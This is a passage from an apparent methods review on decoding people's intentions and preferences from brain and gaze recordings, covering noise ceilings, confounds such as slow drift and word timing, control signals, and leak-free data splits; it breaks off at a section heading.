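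For each person, the researchers selected the 10% of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) in reasoning regions that responded most to solving problems compared with reading premises. They fitted a regression on 80% of the problems to predict those voxels' responses from a language model's activations, then tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this with different splits until every problem had been in the test set. The raw score was the correlation between predicted and measured responses, taking the median across voxels and then across people.

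The ceiling came from other people. The researchers predicted each person's responses from those of the others, using groups of different sizes, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$v = v_0\left(1 - e^{-s/\tau_0}\right)$$

Here v is the score with s people in the group, τ₀ sets how quickly the curve flattens, and v₀ is the level it would reach with infinitely many people. The ceiling was the average v₀ over all voxels and people.

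Across ten language models, the average score was about 76% of the ceiling for all problems together and about 27% within each problem type. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those figures; Xiao and colleagues do not report them.

| | All problems | Syllogisms only | Transitive problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.257 | 0.299 | 0.280 |
| Score as a share of the ceiling | about 76% | about 27% | about 27% |
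| Implied raw correlation | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Implied share of explainable variance | 58% | 7% | 7% |

Xiao and colleagues describe the 76% as a share of "explainable variance", but they divided one correlation by another. The share of variance is the square of that ratio, about 58%. Rahimi and colleagues correctly divide correlations by the ceiling and variances by the ceiling squared. A correlation of 0.20 explains about 4% of all the variance in a typical voxel, including noise.

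The fall from 76% to 27% matters more than the mislabelling. Xiao and colleagues explain that both the brain recordings and the models' activations partly separate syllogisms from transitive problems, and that this largely accounts for the high score on all problems. Little separation is needed, because if the difference between the two types makes up 4% of a voxel's variance, a model that encodes only problem type will correlate with that voxel at 0.20. The researchers also estimated the brain responses to the two types separately, using a different typical response time for each, which may have increased the separation.

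Results from models with random weights support this explanation. These models scored near zero within each problem type but above zero on all problems together. They cannot reason, but Xiao and colleagues kept the trained tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, and the two types are worded differently enough to tell apart. Trained models scored much higher than untrained ones in every comparison, so they capture something more, though that could include a better representation of the difference between the types.

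The results for different brain regions also fit this. Across all problems, the models predicted reasoning regions and "multiple-demand" regions, which respond to many kinds of difficult task, better than language regions. Within each problem type, they predicted multiple-demand regions less well than reasoning regions. The 27% is therefore the better evidence that the models share something with how the brain handles logic, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08.

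Even the 27% depends on a doubtful ceiling. Maier and colleagues conclude that the general method of predicting one person's data from other people's and extrapolating with this curve underestimates the true ceiling, because the curve flattens too soon and doesn't account for the errors a regression makes on new data. A ceiling that is too low makes the normalised score too high. If the true ceiling for all problems were 0.40, for example, the same raw score would be 49% of it. Maier and colleagues also left this method out of their tests on datasets of 100 and 200 stimuli, which they considered too few to fit the regression meaningfully. Xiao and colleagues had 70 problems, about half of them in each type.

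The ceiling for all problems is the lowest of the three, which looks odd. If distinguishing between problem types makes brain activity easier to predict, it should help predictions from other people's brains as well as from language models, so this ceiling should probably be the highest. Sampling error in small datasets could explain the low ceiling, and it could have moved any of the three in either direction. The comparison between the raw score and the ceiling is also slightly uneven because the raw score is a median over voxels and the ceiling is a mean.

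A noise ceiling estimated from other people's recordings is at least defensible for logic, where everyone is trying to reach the same answer, but it would suit preferences poorly. The choice of ceiling does not determine whether the same recordings can improve a model's reasoning through steering or fine-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues also tried.

### Ratings have a ceiling too

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier ratings, which limits how well any decoder of intentions can match those ratings. If a person's ratings reflect what they want 80% of the time, a decoder that always correctly identified what the person wanted would agree with the ratings only 80% of the time. To agree more often, a decoder would have to predict some of the errors in the ratings.

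Researchers can raise this limit by discarding data. In the earlier example of two independent ratings, keeping only the items on which they agree would discard 32% of the items and leave ratings that are right 94% of the time. The perfect decoder's score would rise from 80% to 94% even though the decoder had not changed. Zhang and colleagues also dropped inconsistent trials, so their decoder's 81% agreement applies to images that people judged consistently, while a product would have to handle the other images too.

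A better approach is to keep every trial, estimate the reliability of the ratings from the repeats, and report results with and without the inconsistent trials. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* includes an estimate of this kind for a behavioural measure. It tests whether models that predict fMRI better also produce synthetic sounds that people recognise more easily, and sets the ceiling on that correlation at the geometric mean of the two reliabilities, the same rule as above. Splitting the participants into random halves 1,000 times gave reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.83 for recognisability. With a behavioural reliability of 0.81, even a noiseless brain measure could not correlate with it above 0.90. These figures are for averages over groups of people, and one person's ratings would probably be less reliable.

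Selection has the same effect on neural data. *MouseNet*, a study of the mouse visual cortex, found that keeping only the more reliable neurons raised the noise ceiling for some populations. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, kept only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.05. This is a sensible way to avoid training on noise, as long as readers know how much of the brain the analysis still covers.

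### What a paper should report

A paper should report the raw score, the ceiling and how the ceiling was estimated, along with each person's raw score and ceiling. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) reports much of this. Its tables give brain scores before and after normalisation, and the ceilings, which were estimated from 290 people listening to stories.

Papers should report whether the repeats came from one person or several, how many there were, whether the researchers averaged them, and which voxels or trials they dropped, because small choices can change the score. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* had three repeats of each image, computed three estimates of reliability, and used the highest to offset noisy repeats. Averaging the estimates would have given a lower ceiling and therefore a higher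 normalised score.

When the estimated ceiling is only a lower bound, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised score, capped at 1. For Xiao and colleagues' result on all problems, that range would be 0.20 to 0.76.

Individual results matter because reliability varies widely between people. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, average reliability between scanning sessions ranged from 0.44 for one participant to 0.90 for another, which corresponds to ceilings of about 0.66 and 0.95. A raw correlation of 0.50 would be 75% of the ceiling for the first person and 53% for the second, although an interface would work equally well for both. The model's score also exceeded the supposed ceiling in 17.4% of person-task pairs, and the five least reliable participants accounted for 42% of those cases. An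 average over all participants would hide this, and the model could appear to predict the people with the noisiest recordings best.

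## Confounds and the control signals that rule them out

A model that scores close to the noise ceiling may still be predicting activity that has little to do with what the person wants. Recordings also vary with the length of on-screen words, the time since the session began and eye movements. If one of these factors correlates with the label, it is a confound, because a decoder can use it to predict the label without detecting any intention. To test whether a confound explains a gain, researchers can replace the neural signal with a control signal that keeps some properties of the real recording and removes others. If the system works as well with the control signal, the gain did not depend on the removed properties.

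### Slow drift

Recordings made close together in time resemble each other more than recordings made far apart, partly because electrodes dry out and people tire. This is called temporal autocorrelation. To measure its effect on decoding without any brain activity, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from ten watermelons in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*. They recorded each melon for over an hour, then cut up the recordings and labelled the pieces as if the melons had taken part in well-known experiments. In one, people saw 40 kinds of image, one kind per block, with 50 half-second images in each block. A simple neural network matched the melon recordings to their assigned image labels 88.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. It scored 88.7% on emotion labels and 82.7% on labels for where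 a listener was directing attention.

The network succeeded because pieces of the same block appeared in both the training data and the test data. If x is a piece of the recording, y its label and z the block it came from, then for a melon:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

The network identifies each block from its drift, and it has learned in training which label goes with that block. When Xu and colleagues kept whole blocks out of the training data, accuracy on the emotion and attention labels fell to chance. They could not run this check on the image labels, because each image category had only one block.

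Studies of people often make the same mistake. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, reviewed 101 papers that decoded emotion from DEAP, a public EEG dataset. In 58 of them, the researchers appeared to have cut trials into segments before splitting the data into training and test sets. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of this by decoding whether people found a music video pleasant. Accuracy rose from about 53% with whole trials to over 90% with six segments per trial. When they kept all segments of a trial in the same set, accuracy stayed at about 52%. Pleasantness is close to satisfaction with an answer, so high accuracies from this literature are poor evidence that EEG can provide preference labels.

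Some researchers defend block designs because people respond more consistently when similar items are presented together. Others argue that drift plays only a small part, since their decoders could not match rest periods to the neighbouring blocks. The watermelon recordings show that drift alone can produce very high accuracy, but not how much it contributed to any particular result with people. A new study can avoid this dispute by mixing conditions within each session and testing the decoder on entire held-out sessions.

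### Word length, frequency and position

A more subtle leak affected a widely used method for decoding heard words from MEG. The method takes a three-second window of the recording from the start of each word, and a neural network processes all the windows in a sentence together. Most words are much shorter than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. By matching the shared samples, the network can calculate the time from the start of one word to the start of the next. This narrows down the possible words, since "the" takes less time to say than most nouns.

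Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, tested whether a network could identify words from their timing alone. They replaced the MEG with a synthetic signal unrelated to the speech and cut it at the same moments. With 50 possible words, the network was right 22.3% of the time on real MEG, 22.0% on the synthetic signal, and 22.9% when given only the intervals between words. Accuracy fell to 5.8% when each word had its own synthetic signal, which removed the overlap between segments. That is above the 2% expected from guessing, probably because the network could still use each word's place in the sentence.

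The MEG did contain some information about the words. Processing each window of real MEG on its own removed the shortcut and lowered the network's accuracy to 9.5%, but made its predictions more useful in combination with other evidence. By averaging predictions from five recordings of each word and adding a language model, Jayalath and Parker Jones reduced the error rate on a set of short clinical sentences to 36.6%.

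Word frequency is hard to separate from word length, because common words tend to be short. Raters often favour longer answers, which take longer to read, so a recording that reflects only reading time could predict ratings. Answer length, word frequency and position are all properties of the text (T), so the baseline should include them explicitly.

### Eyes, muscles, hands, arousal and identity

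The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so eye movements produce scalp voltages that are often larger than the brain's responses. Someone who rereads a confusing sentence may produce an eye signal that predicts a low rating. Muscles in the face, jaw and neck also contribute to EEG. A smile or a frown is evidence of what someone thinks, but a webcam could record it more cheaply. Eye and muscle signals belong with behaviour (A), even when an electrode cap picks them up.

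When one hand always means yes and the other always means no, a decoder could learn which hand the person is about to use instead of how they judged the answer. Activity over the brain's motor areas begins to change a second or more before a voluntary movement, so ending the recording 0.3 seconds before the button press, as Zhang and colleagues did, excludes the movement but not all of the preparation. A better design would randomly assign the buttons on each trial and show the assignment only after the person has had time to judge the answer.

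Arousal, meaning how alert or excited someone is, rises with both delight and disgust. If the images people like in a study are also the most striking, a decoder of arousal will seem to detect satisfaction but fail on an image that is striking and horrible. Arousal also tends to fall during a long session. If people rate more harshly as they get bored, signs of tiredness will predict low ratings, even in sessions the decoder wasn't trained on. Adding the trial number to the baseline helps rule this out.

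Recordings also differ recognisably between people and sessions, because skulls differ and the cap never sits in quite the same place. Suppose half the participants approve 80% of answers and the other half approve 20%. A decoder that recognises each person and predicts their usual verdict will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for always predicting approval, even though it has learned nothing about any particular answer. Researchers can control for this by giving the baseline each person's usual approval rate, or by testing whether the decoder can distinguish between answers the same person liked and disliked.

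### How shuffled data misled studies of language models and brains

The best-known warning about confounds in this field concerns brain-predictivity scores. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models on three datasets and reported that GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one of them. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, works by predicting the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Their main dataset contained fMRI from two experiments in which people read short passages, with one scan for each sentence. Nine people read 384 sentences in the first, and six read 243 in the second.

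Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so the training set usually contained neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage. Feghhi and colleagues compared this with contiguous splits, which keep each passage whole. They scored every layer of GPT2-XL both ways, and the ranking of the layers nearly reversed. The early and late layers predicted brain activity best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second. A researcher who used shuffled scores to choose which layer of a model to steer or train would probably have chosen a bad one.

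Feghhi and colleagues then built a model with no linguistic content, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM). It gives each sentence its own column in a table, with a 1 for that sentence and zeros elsewhere, then blurs each 1 across neighbouring sentences in the same passage. The second sentence of a passage, for example, gets a large value in its own column, smaller values in the columns of the first and third sentences, and zeros in the columns for every other passage. OASM therefore encodes only which sentences came close together. With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. With contiguous splits, it scores zero by design, because nothing it has learned applies to a new passage.

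To measure how much of GPT2-XL's success OASM could explain, Feghhi and colleagues calculated:

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{OASM+GPT2-XL}} - R^2_{\text{OASM}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

R² is the share of variance a model predicts in held-out recordings. The fraction is the part of GPT2-XL's score that remains when the regression already includes OASM. Ω was 81.5% in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second.

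Contiguous splits remove this problem but leave other simple explanations. Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity, starting with each sentence's length and position in the passage. They then added static word embeddings, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context.

| Features in the regression | Variance predicted, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
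| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The above plus static word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| The above plus word senses and syntax | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| The above plus GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the second experiment, length, position and static embeddings predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. When Feghhi and colleagues chose the best combination of features for each voxel, those three accounted for 81% of GPT2-XL's score in the first experiment and 90% in the second. Length and position alone accounted for at least 98% of the score of an untrained GPT2-XL. Other researchers had taken the untrained model's score as a sign that its architecture is brain-like.

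The other two datasets had similar problems. In recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of GPT2-XL's score. In fMRI from people listening to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance once the splits were contiguous.

Some of what OASM predicts is probably a response to language rather than an artefact, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. Position may also partly stand in for the build-up of meaning, since activity in the electrode data rises through a sentence as the reader works out what it means. The datasets were also small and noisy, which handicaps a model with 1,600 features per layer more than one with only a few. The results show only that a high score on these datasets cannot distinguish a model that represents meaning from one that represents position.

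### Replies and follow-ups

The same group extended the analysis to 45 models in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, which became Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. When they used contiguous splits and excluded static embeddings, which don't use context, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted brain activity reliably better. Shuffling distorted the electrode results less, and layer scores from shuffled and contiguous splits correlated positively, at 0.52 to 0.61. For the fMRI passages, the correlations were between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations for the words in a sentence.

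Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported doing so. Among 28 studies of other datasets, only one used shuffled splits. The published title says spurious alignment "can emerge" from poor methods, while the preprint's title says illusions of alignment "emerge" from them. The milder wording seems right, because studies with longer stories and more data per person often find that better language models predict brain activity better.

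In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) compared language models with MEG recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Early model layers best matched early brain responses to a word, and deeper layers best matched later ones. This pattern held for both the most and the least predictable words. Untrained versions of the models received the same words in the same order but did not show the pattern and matched brain activity very poorly, so word position alone is unlikely to explain the result. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* similarly reports that correlations with fMRI persist when the number of features is reduced and appear only for models trained on human language.

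Trained language models probably share something with the brain beyond position and word length. But a language model computes its activations from the text, so whatever it shares with the brain is a response to the text. The similarity therefore doesn't show whether a brain recording adds anything about the person reading.

### The control signals, from weakest to strictest

Different control signals remove different confounds. The table assumes that the researchers train and tune a separate system on each control signal.

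| Control signal | What it keeps | What a win for the real recording rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The number and size of the inputs | The system ignores the recording, or any extra input would help |
| Real recordings with trial labels permuted | The general character of brain data, including artefacts | Training on any brain data would help |
| Circularly shifted or phase-randomised recordings | Autocorrelation as well | Slow drift explains the gain |
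| Another person's recording of the same item | What the item evokes in most people, including effects of word length and position | The shared response is enough |
| A signal predicted from the text alone | The part of the response that the text predicts | The system could do without measuring the response to each item |
| Another language model's activations | Detailed information about the text, in an easily usable form | A better representation of the text would do as well |
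| The person's answer, response time and gaze | The person's own reaction, as far as behaviour shows it | Cheaper measurements of the person would do as well |

Random noise is mainly useful for catching systems that don't use the brain signal at all. Many EEG-to-text systems were tested with teacher forcing, which gives the system the correct previous word before it predicts the next one. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) compares EEG with random noise in both training and testing, with and without teacher forcing. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), these comparisons showed that some systems did about as well on noise as on EEG when they used teacher forcing. Failing this control therefore seriously weakens a claim.

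Beating ordinary random noise is weak evidence that a recording carries intention. The noise also lacks drift, eye movements, any mark of the person or session, and any consistent response to an item, so a real recording could beat it for any of those reasons. Jayalath and Parker Jones tested two synthetic signals that contained nothing from a brain. The one that preserved the overlap between windows scored 22.0%, and the other scored 5.8%. A researcher who used only the second as a control would have credited the brain with most of the difference.

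Scrambled recordings are a better control because they are real brain data. Merlin and Toneva fine-tuned one model with fMRI images in the right order and another with the same images in a scrambled order, so that only the match between text and brain activity differed. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) uses a similar control and finds that fine-tuning on scrambled fMRI makes speech models worse at predicting brain activity than they were before. A model tuned on real recordings may therefore beat one tuned on scrambled recordings only because the scrambled ones did damage, so researchers also need to compare it with the original model.

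Permuting single trials also breaks up slow drift, so a system that exploits drift can still beat a permuted control. A circular shift avoids this problem by sliding the whole recording along by several minutes and moving the end round to the beginning. Phase randomisation splits the recording into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave, randomises its timing and recombines the waves. Both methods preserve autocorrelation but break the match between the recording and the items. They also break the match with word length and eye movements, so a system that beats these controls may still rely on either one. A well-chosen shift can preserve some of this structure. For example, if every passage has four sentences with the same timing, shifting by a whole number of passages preserves each sentence's position within its passage.

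Another person's recording of the same item is a stricter control, because it contains the response most people have to the words as well as the effects of their length and position. If swapping one participant's EEG for another's doesn't reduce performance, the system is not using anything personal. The average of many other people's recordings is harder to beat, since averaging removes noise. *EmoMind* (2026), which turns fMRI recorded during video clips into emotional captions, uses a related test to see whether people with more similar brain data get more similar captions. For each clip, it shuffles which pair of people each pair of captions belongs to. But the captions are computed from the brain data, so they could pass this test even if the differences between people's recordings were only noise.

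### Signals predicted from the text

The predicted-signal control uses an encoding model, g, to estimate the brain's response to each item from its text (T). The measured recording is the prediction plus everything the prediction missed:

$$B = g(T) + E$$

Researchers fit a model g on one set of items to predict brain responses B from text T, use it to predict the responses to a new set, and give the system g(T) in place of B. Once g is fixed, its output depends only on the text, so I(Z; g(T) | T) = 0, where Z is the person's intention. The predicted signal therefore cannot add information about Z to a baseline that already has the text. It can still improve performance by acting as a regulariser or by making information in the text easier to use.

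If predicted recordings work as well as measured ones, the measured response to an item added nothing, and the system could have produced the same gain for a new answer without recording anyone's brain activity. Brain data might still have been useful in fitting the encoding model g, which learns how brains generally respond to text. Researchers could check this by fitting a second encoding model to permuted recordings and testing whether its predictions help as much.

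If the measured recording gives better results than the predicted one, then E, the part of the recording that the encoding model g did not predict, contains something useful. That might be the person's intention, but E also includes eye movements, muscle activity, arousal, preparation for the button press, and any response to the text that g missed. A poor encoding model makes this control too easy to beat, so papers should report how well g predicts new recordings, relative to the noise ceiling.

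Predictions are also much less noisy than recordings, which makes the comparison uneven. One solution is to add back the unexplained part of a different trial:

$$\tilde{B}_i = g(T_i) + E_j$$

The artificial recording for item i combines the predicted response to i with the unexplained part of the response to j, another item that the same person saw in the same session. It therefore has realistic noise but lacks the unexplained part of the response to i. If the system does better with the real recording, that missing part must have contributed.

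If g is fitted to other people's recordings, the control leaves out everything personal. Fitting g to the same person's earlier recordings lets the control include lasting tastes, such as a dislike of long answers. If a measured recording beats this second control, it carries information about the person's reaction on this occasion. For a fair comparison, the text-only baseline also needs the person's earlier ratings, because it could learn the same tastes from them.

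Jayalath and Parker Jones gave one model only the time between words, which is close to an extreme version of this test. This one number per word, computed from the speech, worked as well as the full MEG recording in the original decoder.

### Other models, behaviour and the cost of strictness

Another language model's activations can be a harder control to beat than a predicted brain signal, because they don't have to pass through a noisy encoding model and may contain more detail about the text. If these activations help as much as the recordings, developers can get the gain without brain recordings by combining two models. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* includes such a comparison, with speech models tuned towards a larger speech model instead of fMRI. However, this control can't capture differences between people, since it would be the same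 for any two people who read the same text.

Answers, response times and gaze can serve as controls for person-specific information in a brain recording, because they vary with the individual and the occasion. They also capture much of what eye movements and button presses add to the recording. They belong in the same baseline as the text features, because a recording could outperform each control separately but add nothing to the two combined.

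Strict controls can also hide a real effect. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested six small language models on three sets of brain recordings and required each model's score to beat both a simple baseline and the best of several strict controls. The controls included circularly shifted activations, random features with matched autocorrelation, and text with its words shuffled. None of the 414 comparisons passed. But shuffled text still contains the original words, so this control can predict genuine responses to language, and Jia acknowledges that the controls may absorb real signal.

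Comparing a model with the best of several controls is also a demanding test. Jia lists eight strict controls. If eight useless controls had independent, normally distributed scores, the best would on average score about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean by chance, enough to hide a small real effect. The models also fitted the recordings poorly, and only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a raw correlation above zero. Jia's result is therefore weak evidence that larger models with better data would fail too.

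Jia checked that the method could detect an effect by adding an artificial signal to simulated data and confirming that the signal passed every test. A study of brain signals and preferences could similarly take real recordings, add a faint signal that tracks people's verdicts, and strengthen it until the analysis detects it. If the analysis misses an added signal that contributes 0.077 bits, the amount the decoder contributed in the earlier worked example, a null result cannot rule out a real contribution of that size.

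## Testing on intentions the decoder has not seen

A decoder can outperform every control signal and still work only for the people, texts and goals in its training data. To test it on held-out intentions, researchers must know what each person wanted on each trial. They can't get this from the text, or from the rating that the neural signal is meant to improve on, because the baseline already uses both.

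### Finding out what someone wanted

Researchers can assign the goal themselves by having software pick one at random before the recording, show it only to the participant, and keep it out of the tested system's inputs. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, used eye-tracking data from 180 people who each saw a question and then read a paragraph to find the answer. Each paragraph had three possible questions, and different readers got different ones. The paragraph therefore doesn't reveal which question a reader had in mind, and H(Z | T) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A recording can add far more information here than it could with the film-review labels.

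Hadar and colleagues' best model used gaze to pick the right question 49.3% of the time, compared with 33.0% by chance. When both candidate questions concerned the same part of the paragraph, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.9% by chance. A neural signal would have to improve on these figures to justify a headset. Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024), in *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, used the same dataset for an easier task, distinguishing people looking for an answer from people reading normally. Their best single model was 90.3% accurate, compared with 59.0% for reading time per word, which doesn't require an eye tracker.

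An assigned goal may not engage the brain in the same way as a chosen one. *Functional localization and categorization of intentional decisions in humans* (Si, Rowe and Zhang, 2021) combined results from 35 brain-imaging experiments, covering 633 participants. In one design, people either chose whether to add or subtract two numbers or were told which to do, and their answer showed whether they had added or subtracted. Across the experiments, free choices produced more activity than instructed ones, most of all in the medial frontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain.

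More activity doesn't mean that the brain represents the goal differently. In *Proactive Recruitment of Frontoparietal and Salience Networks for Voluntary Decisions*, free choices also increased activity, but the researchers could not decode which colour people had freely chosen or been told to choose. A more direct test is to train a decoder on assigned goals and test it on chosen ones. *Context-Dependence and Context-Invariance in the Neural Coding of Intentional Action* (Wisniewski, 2018) reviews two fMRI experiments that compared assigned and chosen goals, with 19 and 31 people. Both found a shared code in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, but their results differed for the prefrontal cortex.

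Assigned goals are probably a reasonable substitute for freely chosen ones in simple tasks. But the free choices in these experiments were between options with the same outcome, so participants had little reason to care which they picked. The difference may be larger between someone trying to understand their own diagnosis and a volunteer told to imagine doing so.

Real stakes give people a reason to care about their choices. People usually say they would pay more than they really do, which *Altruism costs* calls hypothetical bias. Hakim and colleagues reduced this problem by letting participants take home a product they had chosen. Another method is the auction in *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies. A person states the most they would pay, a computer draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid. The bid affects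 whether they buy but not what they pay, so bidding honestly is the best strategy. In a language-model study, participants could bid part of their fee for an answer, or choose which of two drafts to send as a real email.

A choice shows which of the available options someone preferred, but not why, and a bid may reflect how much money they have as well as how much they want the item. Some choices also can't be carried out. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* mentions distressing moral choices, where giving people what they choose would be impractical or unethical. This method is therefore weakest in the cases that best justify using brain signals, where people may have motives they would rather hide.

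A third source is what people endorse after acting on an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation soon afterwards, and again when their browsing or email suggests they have acted on it. For example, a booking confirmation might trigger the second request after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Their trust in the answers changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. This is weak evidence because participants rated six qualities. Six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time by chance.

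Later ratings have other problems. Someone may forget what the answer said, or mark down good travel advice because the airline cancelled the flight. The extension also never prompts people to re-rate advice they ignored. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as correct.

### How a random split leaks

Suppose four people each read four texts, giving 16 trials, and the goal on each trial is either to check facts or to get the gist. In one badly designed experiment, two people always check facts and the other two always read for the gist, and the recordings reveal only who is reading. In another, everyone checks facts in the same two texts and reads the other two for the gist, and the recordings reveal only which text is being read. The recordings contain nothing about the goal itself in either experiment, but a decoder can still score perfectly on some splits of the trials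 into training and test sets.

| Test set | Accuracy when the recording reveals only the person | Accuracy when it reveals only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | about 100% | about 100% |
| New texts | 100% | 50% |
| New people | 50% | 100% |
| New texts read by new people | 50% | 50% |

Only four of the 1,820 ways to choose four test trials from 16 remove all of one person's trials from the training data. With any other split, the decoder can identify each person in the test set and output the goal paired with that person in training. The same is true of texts.

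The best protection is to vary the goal within each person, within each text and, because brain signals drift slowly, within each session. In this example, each person would read two texts with each goal, and two people would read each text with each goal.

Shubi and colleagues' dataset has the first of these flaws, because each person read all 54 paragraphs with the same type of goal. One of the models they tested, BEyeLSTM, was right 71.4% of the time on new paragraphs from familiar readers but only 61.6% on familiar paragraphs from new readers, probably because it had learned to recognise people. The best single model scored 89.9% and 90.9% on the same two tests, so it could do well without recognising the reader.

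Leaks can also happen before the split. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns against using the whole dataset to choose channels or features, because the test trials then influence the decoder.

### Five splits

Each split below tests a different kind of generalisation.

| What is new in the test | What success shows | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Items, such as texts or answers | The decoder doesn't rely on remembering items | It knows each person's habits |
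| Sessions | The signal survives changes in cap position, tiredness and mood | It works only for people it knows |
| People | People share the signal to some extent | It relies on familiar items |
| Wordings of the same intention | The decoder follows the goal rather than the words used to express it | It works only for the goals it learned |
| Kinds of intention | The decoder has found something more general, such as satisfaction | It detects arousal or effort |

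A decoder can do well on one split and poorly on another. Hadar and colleagues' best model was right 49.9% of the time for new readers, 49.0% for new paragraphs, and 47.8% when both were new. A language model they fine-tuned on the same gaze data reached 43.1% for new readers but only 35.4% for new paragraphs, where chance was 32.7%. Testing only new readers would have made that model look much better than it was.

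A decoder trained to distinguish two goals can't identify a third, so new kinds of intention require a different sort of decoder. One option is a decoder that predicts whether an answer satisfied the person, whatever they wanted. Another is to give the decoder a written description of a candidate goal and have it score how well the recording fits. Hadar and colleagues' models worked this way, so they could handle questions that weren't in the training data. But all of those questions asked for information found in a paragraph. A stricter test would train on goals about content and test on goals about tone or length.

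### A design to copy from language-model research

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) offers a good way to test new wordings, although it used no brain data. Kwon asked whether a language model's activations represent what the sender of a message wants. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that end with exactly the same words, in which a person shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. An earlier clause indicates whether they want recognition or criticism. There were eight versions of the clause for each intention and 60 objects, which gave 120 messages.

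Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations just before it would reply. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings, tested it on messages that used the eighth, and repeated this for every pair. Kwon tested a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a message and not their order, in the same way. Kwon also repeated the analysis ten times with shuffled labels, because a probe with many inputs and few examples can score above 50% by chance. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

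| Classifier | Accuracy on new phrasings |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 6 | 74% |
| Probe at layer 18 | 94% |
| Probe at layer 24 | 100% |
| Best run with shuffled labels | 56% to 61%, depending on the layer |
| Bag of words | 48% |

The probe also reached 100% in five other models. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the label, the probe scored 100% even at layer 6. Without that leak, accuracy started lower and rose with depth, which suggests that the model computes the intention from the sentence.

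The probe might have detected requests rather than intentions, because the messages asking for criticism contained a request and the recognition messages did not. Kwon therefore rewrote the recognition messages as requests too. In the four models tested, the probe's best accuracy was between 96% and 100%, compared with 69% for bag of words. Kwon also removed the stated preference and left only a hint, such as that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe then scored 87% to 95% across six models, and bag of words scored 65%. With a different pair of intentions, wanting support or wanting help, the probe scored 71% to 86% and bag of words scored 57%.

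Kwon trained a new probe for the second pair of intentions, so this result doesn't show that a decoder transfers to a new kind of intention. Kwon also wrote all the messages, and eight wordings is a small sample of how people talk. Messages with the same clause are nearly duplicates, so a study that copies the design should shuffle labels by whole phrasing pair. Eight pairs allow 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, enough for a useful test.

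The study also separates decoding an intention from acting on it. When people wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B avoided offering unwanted feedback only 65% of the time, even though the probe could decode the intention perfectly. Steering raised this to 98% and a plain instruction raised it to 93%, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. When Kwon applied the same steering to people who had asked for criticism, the share who received it fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. A test of steering on held-out intentions should therefore include people who want the opposite.

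A study with brain data would need text that does not reveal the intention. Kwon's messages state or imply it, so H(Z | T), the uncertainty about the intention given the text, is close to zero and a recording could add almost nothing. Researchers could instead show each participant one of two private goals, in one of eight wordings, then record while the participant reads an answer that is the same for both goals. The system would receive the answer and the recording but not the goal. Testing on a wording the decoder has not seen would help rule out a decoder that detects people silently repeating their instructions.

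### Transfer to new people and sessions

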